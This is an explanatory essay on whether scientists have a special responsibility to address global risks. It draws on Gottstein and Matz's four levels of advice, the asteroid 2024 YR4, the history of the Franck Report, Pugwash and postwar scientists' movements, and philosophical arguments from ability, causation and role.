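# Scientists' responsibility for global risks: research, policy advice, the media and education

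## What is the claim that scientists have a special responsibility for global risks?

Since 1945, many scientists have argued that their knowledge gives them duties towards the rest of society, especially where the possible harm is very large, as with nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic. Such duties are a special responsibility, meaning that they fall on some people and not equally on everyone. Gottstein and Matz (2007), a physicist and a lawyer at Max Planck institutes in Germany, give a compact version of this idea in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*. They divide the work of scientific advice into four levels (science, practical policy, the media and education) and write that scientists and scholars "are able, and therefore have a special responsibility" to take on all four.

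The two authors use the word "scholars" because they want economists, historians, psychologists and political scientists to work on the advice alongside the physicists. They call their first level "science and letters", and they think a historian of ethnic conflict carries the responsibility as much as a nuclear engineer does.

A global risk is a danger that could cause grave harm across much of the world. The World Economic Forum's definition, quoted in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), is broader and covers any possible event that could do significant damage to several countries or industries. The book also distinguishes narrower, more severe categories. Global catastrophic risks involve such things as a sudden, large fall in the world's population or the failure of critical global systems, and existential risks involve human extinction or the permanent loss of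 humanity's prospects. Most of the dangers that worry Gottstein and Matz are less extreme. Their list includes nuclear proliferation, terrorism, the weapons trade, mass migration, shortages of food and energy, and pollution. Several of these are already happening, which may be why Gottstein and Matz mostly write of "problems" and reserve the word "risk" for the possible consequences of a policy.

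A latent problem is a danger that exists or is growing but that the public and the authorities have not yet noticed. Gottstein and Matz say scientists should take the long view both because of latent problems and because politicians leave some known problems alone when solving them would not help win the next election. Somebody first has to discover a latent problem, while the difficulty with a neglected one is getting anyone to act.

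### The four levels

Asteroids are a convenient example because the science is fairly straightforward and nobody is to blame for the danger. At the end of 2024, astronomers found one, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032.

At the level of science, the task is to understand a problem's nature, its origins and the possible ways of dealing with it. Gottstein and Matz speak here of "latent and open conflicts", so the work covers hidden dangers as well as known ones. When an astronomer first computes a worrying orbit, the problem is latent because nobody outside the observatory has heard of it. The astronomer needs to know the asteroid's size and path, and how uncertain both are. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the critical date, and the Earth covers a small part of that strip. Better data shorten the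 strip. As long as the Earth stays inside it, the Earth fills a larger share and the odds of an impact rise, until a further observation leaves the Earth outside and the odds drop sharply.

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Parolari (2026) reports in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* that it later rose above 3%, and that after this threat receded, the chance of a collision with the Moon reached 4.3%. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 then ruled out a collision with either body for at least a hundred years. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres.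 An object of that size can wreck a city but would not have been a global risk, though the steps would be much the same for one that was.

At the level of practical policy, scientists work out options, which are courses of action open to a decision-maker, stated with their expected costs, benefits and risks. Faced with a threatening asteroid, a government could go on watching for another year, which is cheap but uses up time that a space mission would need. It could also send a probe to take measurements, try to knock the object off course, prepare to evacuate the region under the likely track, or do nothing. Each of these has effects outside astronomy, so an astronomer could not do the analysis alone. For instance, a push that was too weak might move the point of impact from one country into another, which would be partly a legal matter. Gottstein and Matz want such effects checked, to see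 whether one party will bear most of the burden while another benefits, and whether later generations will be burdened for the present one's gain.

Scientists already had a procedure for warning governments about the asteroid 2024 YR4. Space Daily reports that two days after the odds of an impact passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent a formal warning to the UN's space office, under a protocol that was more than ten years old but had never been used. It is hard to think of a similar warning for nationalism or food shortages, or of a number that would trigger it.

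The third level is the media. Politicians and the public have to know the situation so that they support the required measures, "even if unpopular at the outset". A deflection mission would require a lot of money years before the impact, and it might turn out to have been unnecessary. Someone would have to explain on television what a 3% chance of impact means and why the estimate may rise before it falls to zero. Voters who had not heard this in advance could easily conclude from the rise that disaster was certain, and then decide when the estimate fell that the astronomers had been wrong all along.

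Education takes the longest of the four to have an effect. Young people should learn about the state of global affairs so that future leaders are ready for the tasks they will face. Knowledge, the authors write, "is not inherited, it must be taught and learned". Today's schoolchildren will be voters, and some of them ministers, when a later asteroid is found. In the asteroid case, education would mean teaching them about orbits and probability, and perhaps about who decides when several countries lie under the possible path.

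### From ability to duty

The argument depends on the word "therefore", and Gottstein and Matz add no further premise to support it. They also say little about "able". The best source on that is Gottstein's earlier chapter in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*, which credits scientists with several advantages over politicians and diplomats. Scientists are used to sorting complicated facts and to changing their conclusions when new facts come in. They can often propose alternatives and estimate the costs, risks and benefits of each. They can think in decades, because they usually do not have to win elections, and they are used to working with colleagues abroad.

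This portrait is flattering, and Gottstein says he drew it from his own experience of negotiations. He does not compare scientists with judges or career civil servants, who do not stand for election either. He also says that scientists often know too little about political life, so their technical solutions overlook what people will accept. In the paper with Matz, he adds that experts are not always able or willing to look beyond their own speciality, and that the media listen to Nobel laureates even on subjects outside their field.

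So the ability is uneven, and much of it belongs to groups drawn from several disciplines. This leaves some doubt about who has the duty. The sentence about the four levels refers to "scientists and scholars", whereas the passage about raising the alarm refers to "the institutions of science". The more plausible reading is that scientists as a body must see that all four kinds of work get done, and that each scientist owes some share of it, though the paper does not specify how much. It seems unlikely that every astronomer is expected to estimate the cost of an evacuation, write for newspapers and visit schools.

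The claim comes with two rules. Scientists should set out the options, with the risks, costs and benefits of each, and leave the choice to politicians. When the authorities seem not to notice signs of danger, scientific institutions also have a duty to point out the facts, the possible consequences and any available remedies without waiting to be asked.

### The authors and their conferences

Klaus Gottstein (1924–2020) was a particle physicist for about twenty years before he turned to politics. As a young man he learned to detect particles with photographic emulsions under Cecil Powell in Bristol, and he analysed cosmic-ray data from balloon flights that Powell and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi had organised. These details come from the obituary by the Federation of German Scientists, VDW's *Klaus Gottstein*. Powell signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the 1955 appeal against nuclear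 weapons, and the conferences at which Gottstein and Matz presented their paper are named after Amaldi.

Gottstein's interest in politics began while he was still doing physics. In 1962 he sent friends and colleagues a memorandum proposing an independent republic of scholars, loosely modelled on the Vatican, with its own media to publish its findings worldwide. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker talked him out of it. Weizsäcker dreaded the nonsense its media would broadcast, and thought scientists had less trouble getting a hearing than working out sensible proposals.

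From 1971 to 1974 Gottstein served as science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington. In his chapter he describes having to calm the State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission after West Germany bought some enriched uranium from the Soviet Union. Until then the Americans had been the only supplier, and they wondered whether West Germany was drifting out of the Western camp. He argued that the purchase was purely commercial because the Soviet uranium cost less. He also discovered that the ambassador signed his reports and sometimes reworded them. He concluded that a scientist who wants to be useful to a government has to learn its procedures, and his paper with Matz is practical in the same way throughout.

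After Washington, Klaus Gottstein joined Weizsäcker's institute in Starnberg, and in 1984 the Max Planck Society gave him his own research unit for questions on the border of science and politics, according to the Max Planck Institute for Physics' *Mourning for Professor Dr. Klaus Gottstein*. He died at 96 after a coronavirus infection.

Nele Matz was at the start of her career. She had finished her doctorate in Heidelberg in 2003, according to WMU's *Nele Matz-Lück*. Now named Matz-Lück, she is a professor of public law at Kiel and works mainly on the law of the sea and the environment. She presumably wrote the parts of the paper on how law can protect an adviser's independence.

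The two authors spoke in Trieste in 2004 to an audience that hardly needed convincing, which may explain why the step from ability to duty takes up one sentence. By then Gottstein had given decades to two series of meetings:

- The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, have brought scientists and public figures together since 1957, in private and as individuals, to look for ways of reducing the danger of war. Street (2025), in *Pugwash dialogue across divides*, tells their story as one of dialogue between opponents. They shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, and Gottstein attended 42 of their meetings.
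- The Amaldi Conferences, which began in Rome in 1988, bring together members of national academies of sciences, mostly to discuss arms control. Their main purpose is to maintain a supply of independent experts who can answer government experts in parliamentary hearings and in the press.

The four levels draw partly on Pugwash. In a 2015 speech reprinted in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Bartosch, Neuneck and Wunderle, 2017), Gottstein summed up Rotblat's aims for the movement: to advise governments on their options, to brief independent scientists on the problems in detail, and to alert the public so that it can support unpopular but necessary measures. These aims match the levels of policy, science and the media quite closely, but none of them covers the fourth level, educating the young.

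The claim also covers more risks than the conference where it was made covered in practice. In *The Amaldi Conferences*, Gottstein (2011) describes how he pressed for years to extend the meetings to other global problems, such as climate change and the loss of species. The organisers allowed only what they called a "window" for these topics in a programme about weapons.

### What is in dispute

One dispute is whether the duty exists. Being able to do something does not usually oblige a person to do it, and supporters of the duty disagree about what else is needed. In his preface to Beard and colleagues' book, the astronomer Martin Rees says that scientists have an obligation to promote beneficial applications "of their work", which ties the duty to what they have produced. Ulrich Bartosch, then chairman of the VDW, gave two grounds when he opened the 2015 meeting: nuclear weapons came out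 of scientific curiosity and know-how, and scientists were the ones who knew the danger. These grounds do not always apply together. Astronomers do not create asteroids, so if they have a special duty to warn of one, it must come from what they know or can do.

People who accept the duty to inform disagree about how far it extends. Gottstein reports that one view at the 1989 Amaldi meeting was that academies should solve problems and leave public opinion and political pressure alone. Rees wants scientists to work with campaigning organisations and to enlist charismatic people who can change the public's mind. Gottstein and Matz are not entirely consistent on this point. They say scientists should present options, but they also write that, if necessary, the public "must be convinced" that the scientific advice is sound and that politicians should follow it. It is difficult to see how anyone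 could do that while staying neutral between the options.

It is unclear how much scientists' warnings and advice change what governments do. Gottstein and Matz concede that the planet would be in a different state if the best advice were always available and governments heeded it, and they find it hard to say how far the later Pugwash meetings influenced decisions. The asteroid 2024 YR4 provides little evidence because, although astronomers found a danger, measured it and passed on the warning, the all-clear came before any government had to pay for a deflection mission or defend one to its voters.

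## How did scientists come to claim this duty?

Scientists took part in politics well before the atomic bomb. *Disrupting Science* (Moore, 2007), a sociologist's account of American scientists who opposed military research, mentions groups that organised against fascism and racism in the 1930s. It also mentions the eugenicists who worked with politicians to "purify" the American race. The case for speaking up became much stronger in 1945, because the scientists who had built the bomb knew of a danger they had helped create and hardly anyone else had heard of.

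### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists chaired by the physicist James Franck wrote a secret report for the Secretary of War. They worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) claimed no authority on national or international policy. But the scientists wrote it because events had put them in the position of "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" while the rest of mankind knew nothing of it. In Gottstein and Matz's terms, the bomb was a latent problem, and the duty to speak came from knowing about it.

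Franck and colleagues also thought scientists could no longer disclaim direct responsibility for what people did with their discoveries, because nuclear weapons were too dangerous, especially as science could offer no adequate defence against them. Seventy years later, Bartosch gave the same two grounds for responsibility, making the danger and knowing about it.

Most of the report is about policy. It argues that the United States could not stay safe by keeping its methods secret, since foreign physicists already understood the basic facts, or by buying up the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union probably had its own. It also argues that a larger stockpile would not help much against an enemy who struck first. It predicts that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

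They then compared ways of revealing the bomb to the world. A surprise attack on Japan might save American lives, but the United States would lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control. A demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, would preserve that trust, and the United States could still use the bomb later if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought it might be better to put off even the demonstration, because demonstrating the bomb would start an arms race. This is fairly close to the method Gottstein and Matz recommend, except that Franck's group also said which option it preferred.

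The report did not prevent the attack on Hiroshima. Ten days before Franck's group finished it, the government's Interim Committee had concluded that the bomb should be dropped on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had earlier taken his ideas about international control privately to Winston Churchill, who angrily rejected them. According to the CERN Courier, Albert Einstein then suggested telling leading scientists in other countries directly, but Bohr thought they should respect wartime secrecy. Franck's group also kept to official channels, so in 1945 they understood their duty as being to warn the government before the public.

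The public first read the Franck Report in May 1946, in a version that the Manhattan Project's censors had altered. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compares the texts and finds that several of the cuts had no technical justification. As far as he can make out, one inked-out sentence expressed the fear that an unannounced attack would make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

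### Going public

For two months after Hiroshima, the project's scientists said little in public because the War Department had asked them not to. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) dates the end of this silence to 3 October 1945, when the department released the May–Johnson bill. The scientists believed the bill would put nuclear research under military control and prolong wartime secrecy. By the end of the month, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later renamed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older. Laboratory leaders who already advised the government, such as Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, stayed out.

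The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says its founders felt a duty, as experts and as citizens, to educate Americans about the dangers of the atomic age. Its first aims included spreading the facts people needed to judge the social effects of new science and promoting policies that would secure the benefits of science for everyone. The FAS therefore informed the public and lobbied from the beginning, and its founders seem to have been comfortable doing both.

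The lobbying had some success at home. The May–Johnson bill failed, and in August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* calls the organisation "instrumental" in this and puts its membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948. International control mattered more to the members, but the United Nations talks on it ended in deadlock.

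Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine in October 1945 that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017), the two men and their Chicago colleagues also started the *Bulletin*, whose first issue, a six-page newsletter, came out that December. The *Bulletin*'s own *About us* page lists its two original missions as urging fellow scientists to help shape policy and helping the public understand what the bombings meant. Two years later the editors put a clock on the cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, partly to attract more readers.

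The movement did not last long in this form. Drueding describes scientists who claimed authority over nuclear politics as well as nuclear physics, and who could not or would not separate the two when critics asked them to. Anti-communist suspicion then made such claims risky. Moore cites the historian Jessica Wang's finding that scientists made up more than half of the people the federal government investigated between 1947 and 1954. The movement began to instruct its members, in memos, to separate political opinions carefully from scientific facts, and by 1950 lack of money and political trouble had more or less closed it down. Its members adopted the rule that scientists should stick to the facts at least partly out of fear, though the rule also has a respectable philosophical defence.

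### Bernal's "special responsibility"

The phrase "special responsibility" entered the debate from the political left. In July 1946 the British Association of Scientific Workers, a trade union with about 16,000 members, invited similar bodies to London to found a World Federation of Scientific Workers (WFSW). The physicist Patrick Blackett, who opened the meeting, complained that national academies could not express even faintly controversial opinions and had no contact with ordinary scientists in industry (Blackett, 1946, *Report of the international conference to inaugurate the world federation*). He wanted the new body to discuss how scientists should behave when their work might be dangerous to the world. He saw this as a matter of personal conscience, national responsibility and law.

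The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a committed Marxist, drafted the constitution of the World Federation of Scientific Workers. The Federation of American Scientists' *To Whom Are Public Interest Scientists Responsible?* (1976) quotes a passage from that constitution that also appears in the World Federation's *Charter for Scientific Workers* (1948), adopted in Prague. According to the passage, scientists have the main responsibility for developing science, since they alone understand the work, but they share responsibility for its use with the public. They do not control governments or industry, but they have "a special responsibility" to speak up when the abuse or neglect of scientific knowledge would harm society.

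The word "neglect" makes Bernal's clause broader than anything in the Franck Report. Under it, scientists should object when a government neglects science by letting people die of a preventable disease, as well as when it abuses science by building a terrible weapon. The Charter's reason is that a scientist "has or can easily acquire knowledge inaccessible to the public". This argument from ability, also found in Gottstein and Matz, applies to scientists who have never worked on anything dangerous.

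The Charter also anticipates their four levels surprisingly well. Under it, scientists should study what their field implies for social and political problems and try to get this knowledge understood and acted on. They should take part in making policy at all levels, governments should pay for a publicity service for science, and every child should learn some science at school. Several of these are demands on governments more than duties of scientists, and much of the rest of the Charter is about pay, pensions and holidays. The WFSW argued that scientists could carry out their responsibilities only under decent working conditions.

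Bernal thought the duty could achieve little without a change of economic system. In *Science for Peace and Socialism*, a reissue of a text from about 1949, Bernal and Cornforth (2025) argue that a scientist's goodwill and ability have no value outside a planned effort free of monopoly capitalism, war preparations and colonial exploitation. They admired Soviet science and blamed Western governments for its isolation. Opponents such as the chemist Michael Polanyi replied that planning science for social ends would destroy its autonomy, and the physicist Percy Bridgman denied that scientists had any such special duty.

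Two FAS representatives attended the London meeting, but the FAS declined to join as the Cold War set in. Ienna (2022) describes the WFSW as an independent movement of scientists that gradually lost its political autonomy. By 1976 many people in the West regarded it as a Soviet front. The FAS's director, Jeremy Stone, attended the WFSW's anniversary meeting that year. His report, *After Thirty Years* (Federation of American Scientists, 1976), includes the case of Ivan Malek, a Czech scientist and former WFSW vice-president. Malek refused to recant after the suppression of the Prague Spring. The authorities barred him from his own laboratory and removed references to his work, and the WFSW apparently made no formal protest because it feared losing its Czech affiliate.

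This is a serious failure for a body whose founding documents asked scientists to resist the suppression of scientific knowledge, but it does not make Bernal's clause wrong. The FAS itself said in 1976 that progressive scientists in the West largely agreed with the clause, and that its own constitution had expressed the same sentiments earlier.

### Manifestos and committees, 1955–1960

The hydrogen bomb brought scientists back into public view. The philosopher Bertrand Russell launched the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955, with eleven signatories, nearly all of them Nobel laureates. They asked scientists to hold a politically neutral meeting to assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. They also reported that experts' views of the danger seemed to depend on their knowledge rather than their politics, and that the best informed were the gloomiest. If so, scientists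 from hostile countries could agree on the facts, and a joint statement from them would be hard to dismiss as propaganda.

The meeting took two years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru had offered to hold it in India, but the Suez Crisis prevented this, and the organisers turned down an offer from the shipowner Aristotle Onassis to pay for a meeting in Monaco. The Canadian-born industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it instead, and it took place in July 1957 in his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash Conferences asked scientists to talk privately with the other side in the Cold War, whereas the FAS had asked them to educate the public and to lobby.

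In April 1957, three months before that first conference, 18 West German nuclear scientists published a declaration in Göttingen while their government was considering nuclear weapons for its armed forces. The Max Planck Society's *Scientists unite for peace. The Göttingen Manifesto against nuclear weapons* names Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker among those who warned of the dangers and urged the country to give up such weapons voluntarily. The signatories also declared that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. Unlike Franck's group, who had advised on a weapon they had already built, the Göttingen scientists were refusing to work on one their country did not yet have, which gave the government a practical reason to listen. In 1959 Weizsäcker and several of the others helped to found the Federation of German Scientists (VDW), Gottstein's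 later home, as a permanent organisation for this kind of work.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the largest American scientific society, moved more cautiously. At the end of 1955 it set up a five-member committee under the biochemist Ward Pigman to study how science relates to social issues. In its provisional report of 1956, quoted in Physics Today's *The Social Aspects of Science* (1957), the committee urged scientific groups to reconsider "their traditional 'isolationist' positions" and accept a place in the democratic process. A successor committee, led by the biologist Barry Commoner, was more specific in its 1960 report, *Science and Human Welfare*. It argued that scientists should give citizens the relevant facts and estimates of what alternative policies would do, and that citizens should then choose. This is nearly the same as Gottstein and Matz's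 rule about options, except that the public chooses instead of politicians.

### Refusing, informing and disrupting

By 1960, scientists who accepted this duty had several incompatible ideas of what it required. Moore studies three American organisations that each based its programme on one of these ideas.

| Organisation | Founded | What it asked of scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Society for Social Responsibility in Science | 1949 | Refuse work that is likely to be used for destruction |
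| Committee for Nuclear Information | 1958 | Give citizens the facts and take no position |
| Science for the People | 1968–69 | Take political action and put science at the service of the disadvantaged |

The Society for Social Responsibility in Science grew out of religious pacifism. Victor Paschkis, an engineer at Columbia University, organised it at the urging of the pacifist leader A. J. Muste, and some of its members were Quakers. They believed that physicists faced the same moral question as anybody else, how to live a decent life, and that it was more urgent for physicists only because of the military's new role in research. The Society rarely acted as a body. It gave its members moral support and hoped that others would follow their example, but Moore finds that it never became much more than a forum for discussion.

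The Committee for Nuclear Information began in St Louis, where scientists from Washington University, including Commoner, joined members of religious, women's and labour groups who were worried about nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Many of the founders opposed the tests, but the scientists persuaded the others to confine the Committee to explaining the health effects of fallout. According to Moore, they did so partly because taking sides was still politically dangerous, earlier attempts to agree on a common position had failed, and scientists were publicly disputing the health effects. The founders also made the democratic argument that citizens could not judge the tests without information from someone other than the government. It is hard to tell how much each reason counted, and the neutral stance probably suited people who held quite different views of it.

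The Committee's best-known project was a survey of baby teeth. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and ends up in children's bones and teeth. Since children lose their first teeth anyway, researchers could measure their exposure without harming anyone. Families eventually sent in about 300,000 teeth. Results published in 1961 showed that children born later in the 1950s, after more tests, had absorbed more strontium-90 than those born earlier. Parents could learn from the survey that fallout had reached their own children, but not how much disease it would cause, which was much harder to determine.

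In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People often give the tooth survey some of the credit, and it most likely did add to the public pressure for a ban, though there is no good way to tell whether the treaty would have come without it. The dates fit, and the treaty banned the tests that spread fallout while allowing underground ones, as one would expect if fallout was what worried the public. But the governments had been negotiating since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given them another strong reason to agree. Moore doubts that policy change is the right test for such groups, because their methods can serve as a model for later activists even when a campaign fails.

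The Committee's method became a model for other groups, and then a target of criticism. In 1969 faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists, which combined information with advocacy. Science for the People, founded at about the same time by opponents of the Vietnam War, rejected the Committee's approach as too timid. Its members thought that science already served the military and the wealthy, so handing out neutral facts would change nothing. They interrupted scientific meetings, refused professional awards or used the ceremonies to make speeches, and demanded that speakers discuss the political implications of their work. They also did a lot of practical work, such as sending books and instruments to Vietnamese scientists and helping Central American farmers design new ways of growing crops.

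Some critics of military research went much further than interrupting meetings, picketing scientists' homes and in a few cases physically attacking the scientists. *Time* magazine named American scientists its "Men of the Year" for 1960, but ten years later *The Nation* called science a "war/space machine".

Moore's main finding is that over this period scientists lost authority while scientific knowledge gained it. Scientists became less able to make claims about nature without challenge, or to settle what those claims meant for politics, yet political disputes relied more and more on scientific claims. These changes are compatible because a resident who distrusts the government's radiation expert, for example, may find another expert, and both sides will then argue with measurements. Moore thinks the activists contributed by making public the disagreements that scientists had once kept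 among themselves, and by giving other people the information to join in. She also lists the thalidomide disaster, pollution, new rules on medical experiments and the growth of government regulation as causes. Her explanation is plausible, though a change this broad would be hard to trace to a few organisations.

If she is right, scientists who took up the duty helped weaken the special standing that made people listen to them. This was close to the St Louis committee's purpose, since it wanted citizens to depend less on experts. The loss of standing is more of a problem for Gottstein and Matz, who need the public to trust scientific advice enough to support unpopular measures.

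### Responsible to whom?

The worry about public standing split scientists in the 1970s. In its December 1976 newsletter, the FAS distinguished two meanings of "scientific responsibility" that people often confused. In the narrower meaning, scientists are responsible to the scientific community. They should not damage its reputation by making claims they cannot prove, campaigning alongside non-scientists or appealing to the public over their colleagues' heads. In the broader meaning, they are responsible to society. Public decisions nearly always go beyond what science has established, so scientists who want to be useful must be willing to do the same. Both sides condemned faked data and plagiarism, but they disagreed about whether scientists should enter public debate, which the narrower view tends to discourage and the broader view makes a duty.

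Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, took the narrower view. He complained that scientists who became advocates were often more advocate than scientist, and that this had harmed the public's opinion of science. He thought scientists should present the facts and leave the decision to policymakers and the public. The FAS replied that he had left out the work between presenting facts and making a decision. It argued that facts alone seldom settle a policy, so decision-makers also need someone to draw tentative inferences from them and work out the options. The FAS also asked whether Congress, the press and the public would have thought better of science if the atomic scientists had shown no interest in controlling the bomb.

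The FAS was less sure how to keep scientists honest once they had entered the debate. It thought they should state their assumptions, qualify their remarks and admit weaknesses in their own arguments, but it doubted that scientific societies could enforce this. It also thought that professional codes, such as those of doctors and lawyers, often became self-serving. It preferred to rely on open criticism and on the judgement of other scientists with experience of public controversy. This conclusion suited an organisation that lobbied Congress, and it assumes that bad arguments lose in public, which can be a slow process.

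The newsletter also gave its readers practical problems. In one, a scientist's experiments suggest that a common additive is dangerous, but confirming this will take another year of tests. The health authorities are willing to run the tests and ask the scientist not to talk to the press in the meantime. A scientist who thinks first of the profession's reputation would probably wait, but putting the public first means considering everyone who will be exposed to the additive during that year. The FAS invited its members to send in their reflections and did not offer an answer.

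## Why would scientists have a duty that other people do not?

The scientist in the Federation of American Scientists' puzzle, who suspects that a common additive is dangerous, has an obvious reason to speak, which is that hardly anyone else knows. Gottstein and Matz appeal to something similar when they move from ability to responsibility. With the missing steps filled in, the argument from ability might run as follows:

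1. Scientists can do the work at all four levels: science, practical policy, the media and education.
2. Other people cannot do it as well.
3. The harm at stake is grave.
4. Whoever is best placed to prevent a grave harm, at a bearable cost, should do so.
5. So scientists should do the work.

Premise 4 is needed because ability alone does not create a duty. A strong swimmer may be able to swim the English Channel, but nobody thinks she ought to. But if she is the only swimmer on a beach where a child is drowning, she ought to try to save the child, because a life depends on it and she risks little.

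The claim that scientists can do the work is most convincing for research. Scientific American's *Scientists’ powers and ways they shouldn’t use them* compares the scientist to Spider-Man, whose great power brings great responsibility. Scientists know how to trace the cause of an outbreak or check whether a proposed energy source is physically possible, and they have laboratories, particle accelerators and research animals that other people cannot use. These skills and facilities don't make them good at policy or television. Astin (1957), in *Scientists and Public Responsibility*, quotes the physiologist A. V. Hill, who thought most scientists were "quite ordinary folk" whose critical habits did not prevent wishful thinking in everyday affairs.

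Whether other people could do the work as well depends on the level. Nobody can replace the astronomer who computes an orbit. But journalists already have a large audience and are usually better at explaining things to it, and teachers know how to teach children. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski, whom Astin also quotes, thought the scientist had no choice but to become a teacher, because statesmen and voters did not understand the simplest implications of science. That lack of understanding is a good reason for scientists to give journalists and teachers a clear account of the facts and to correct their mistakes, but a weaker reason for scientists to present programmes or write textbooks themselves.

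The harm is certainly grave if the danger is nuclear war or a pandemic. With a latent problem, though, nobody knows how grave the harm is until someone does the research, and most research uncovers no danger. By this argument, therefore, an astronomer who has found a threatening asteroid has a strong duty, and an astronomer who might look for one has a weaker duty. How much weaker depends on her chance of finding something and on what else she could do with the time.

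The rescue principle in premise 4 seems right, but the list omits two conditions that the argument also needs. Helping must not demand too much of scientists, and their work must have some chance of preventing the harm, which it may not if governments ignore them. Astin, who directed the US National Bureau of Standards, believed that scientists could contribute most by doing their professional work well, so time spent on anything else takes them away from their most useful work. Many physicists seem to have been unwilling to give up much. The American Institute of Physics asked 16,000 of them for money around 1956, partly to improve public understanding of physics, and about a year later fewer than one in eight had responded. Roughly half the country's physicists had given in 1943, when the Institute wanted a headquarters building. Astin allowed that some who did not respond might have disagreed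 with the programme, but he still thought they were neglecting a public responsibility.

Someone could also take the rescue principle too far. *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (Bronowski, 1956) mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Being well placed to know about the bomb did not entitle Fuchs to decide who should have it, because that decision belonged to the nation.

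Even if all the premises hold, scientists would not owe this work simply because they are scientists. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, illustrates this with a drowning child. The only person close enough to save the child ought to do it, but "closest person" is not a role with its own duties. Everybody has the duty, and that person happens to be the one who can carry it out. The argument from ability likewise supports a special responsibility, but one that can shift from person to person. A nurse who is the first to notice a cluster of strange pneumonias has it too, and an astronomer loses some of it when someone better informed takes over. Astin held much the same view, that scientists' responsibilities as citizens differ from other people's more in degree than in kind.

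### Causation, privilege and role

People who help create a danger usually have a greater duty to address it than bystanders do. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 once it was clear that Germany would not have one, and campaigned against nuclear weapons for most of the next sixty years. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, said in a 1947 lecture quoted by Jalloh that physicists felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for the bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Moral Responsibility of Scientists*, another veteran of the bomb project describes helping start a group at Oak Ridge to warn the public about the danger. He then spent his career trying to turn nuclear power into a clean source of energy.

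Having helped to create a risk could give someone a duty to work on safeguards, advise governments and warn the public. This reason applies to the engineers, managers and officials who built the bomb as much as to the scientists, and it applies to no one when the risk is an asteroid. Oppenheimer spoke of "the physicists" as a group, but it is hard to see why a physicist born in 1990 would share responsibility for the bomb.

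Another argument is that scientists owe something in return for their privileges, since taxpayers pay for much of their training and equipment and often let them choose their own problems. This would cover most university researchers, and it would apply with less force to those in private companies. But it is hard to say what they owe. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whose list of duties Scientific American reports, thinks scientists should not unjustly turn public resources into private profit and should use their research for the public good. A plant breeder who develops a better wheat has presumably served the public good without ever thinking about war or pandemics. Privilege alone also doesn't seem to create a duty to warn the government about risks, since nobody expects that of state-funded opera singers.

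Scientists also have role responsibilities, which come with the position. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas lists the main ones: to report data honestly, share important results, answer valid criticism, review other scientists' work and train the next generation properly. These cover the level of science and a small part of education. Some jobs add more. Astin describes government science administrators whose work includes putting the facts before elected officials, and an astronomer on an asteroid survey is employed largely to look for threats. Bernal's clause was meant to add a duty to speak up to every scientist's role, though it is doubtful that a trade-union charter could bind people who never joined the union.

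How far these grounds apply depends on the scientist and the danger. A botanist who has never worked on weapons, for example, did not help to cause the nuclear danger. Her salary obliges her to do useful work and her role obliges her to do it honestly, but she can meet both obligations by studying plants. Her ability gives her no special duty either, because she knows no more about missiles than any well-read neighbour. If she recognises a new fungus that could destroy much of the world's wheat, however, she may be one of very few people who can raise the alarm, and that ability gives her a strong duty to do so. She might also have a duty concerning nuclear war if governments needed to know what a dark, cold summer would do to crops.

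### Recklessness and negligence

Douglas starts from general responsibilities, the duties that everyone has. A role usually adds to these, as when new parents acquire duties to their child. Occasionally a role takes a duty away, as when a defence lawyer keeps quiet about a client's past crimes that other people would have to report. That exemption is acceptable because the legal system gives somebody else the job of uncovering crime. Scientists who leave the consequences of their research to others are claiming a similar exemption, and Douglas asks who those others would be.

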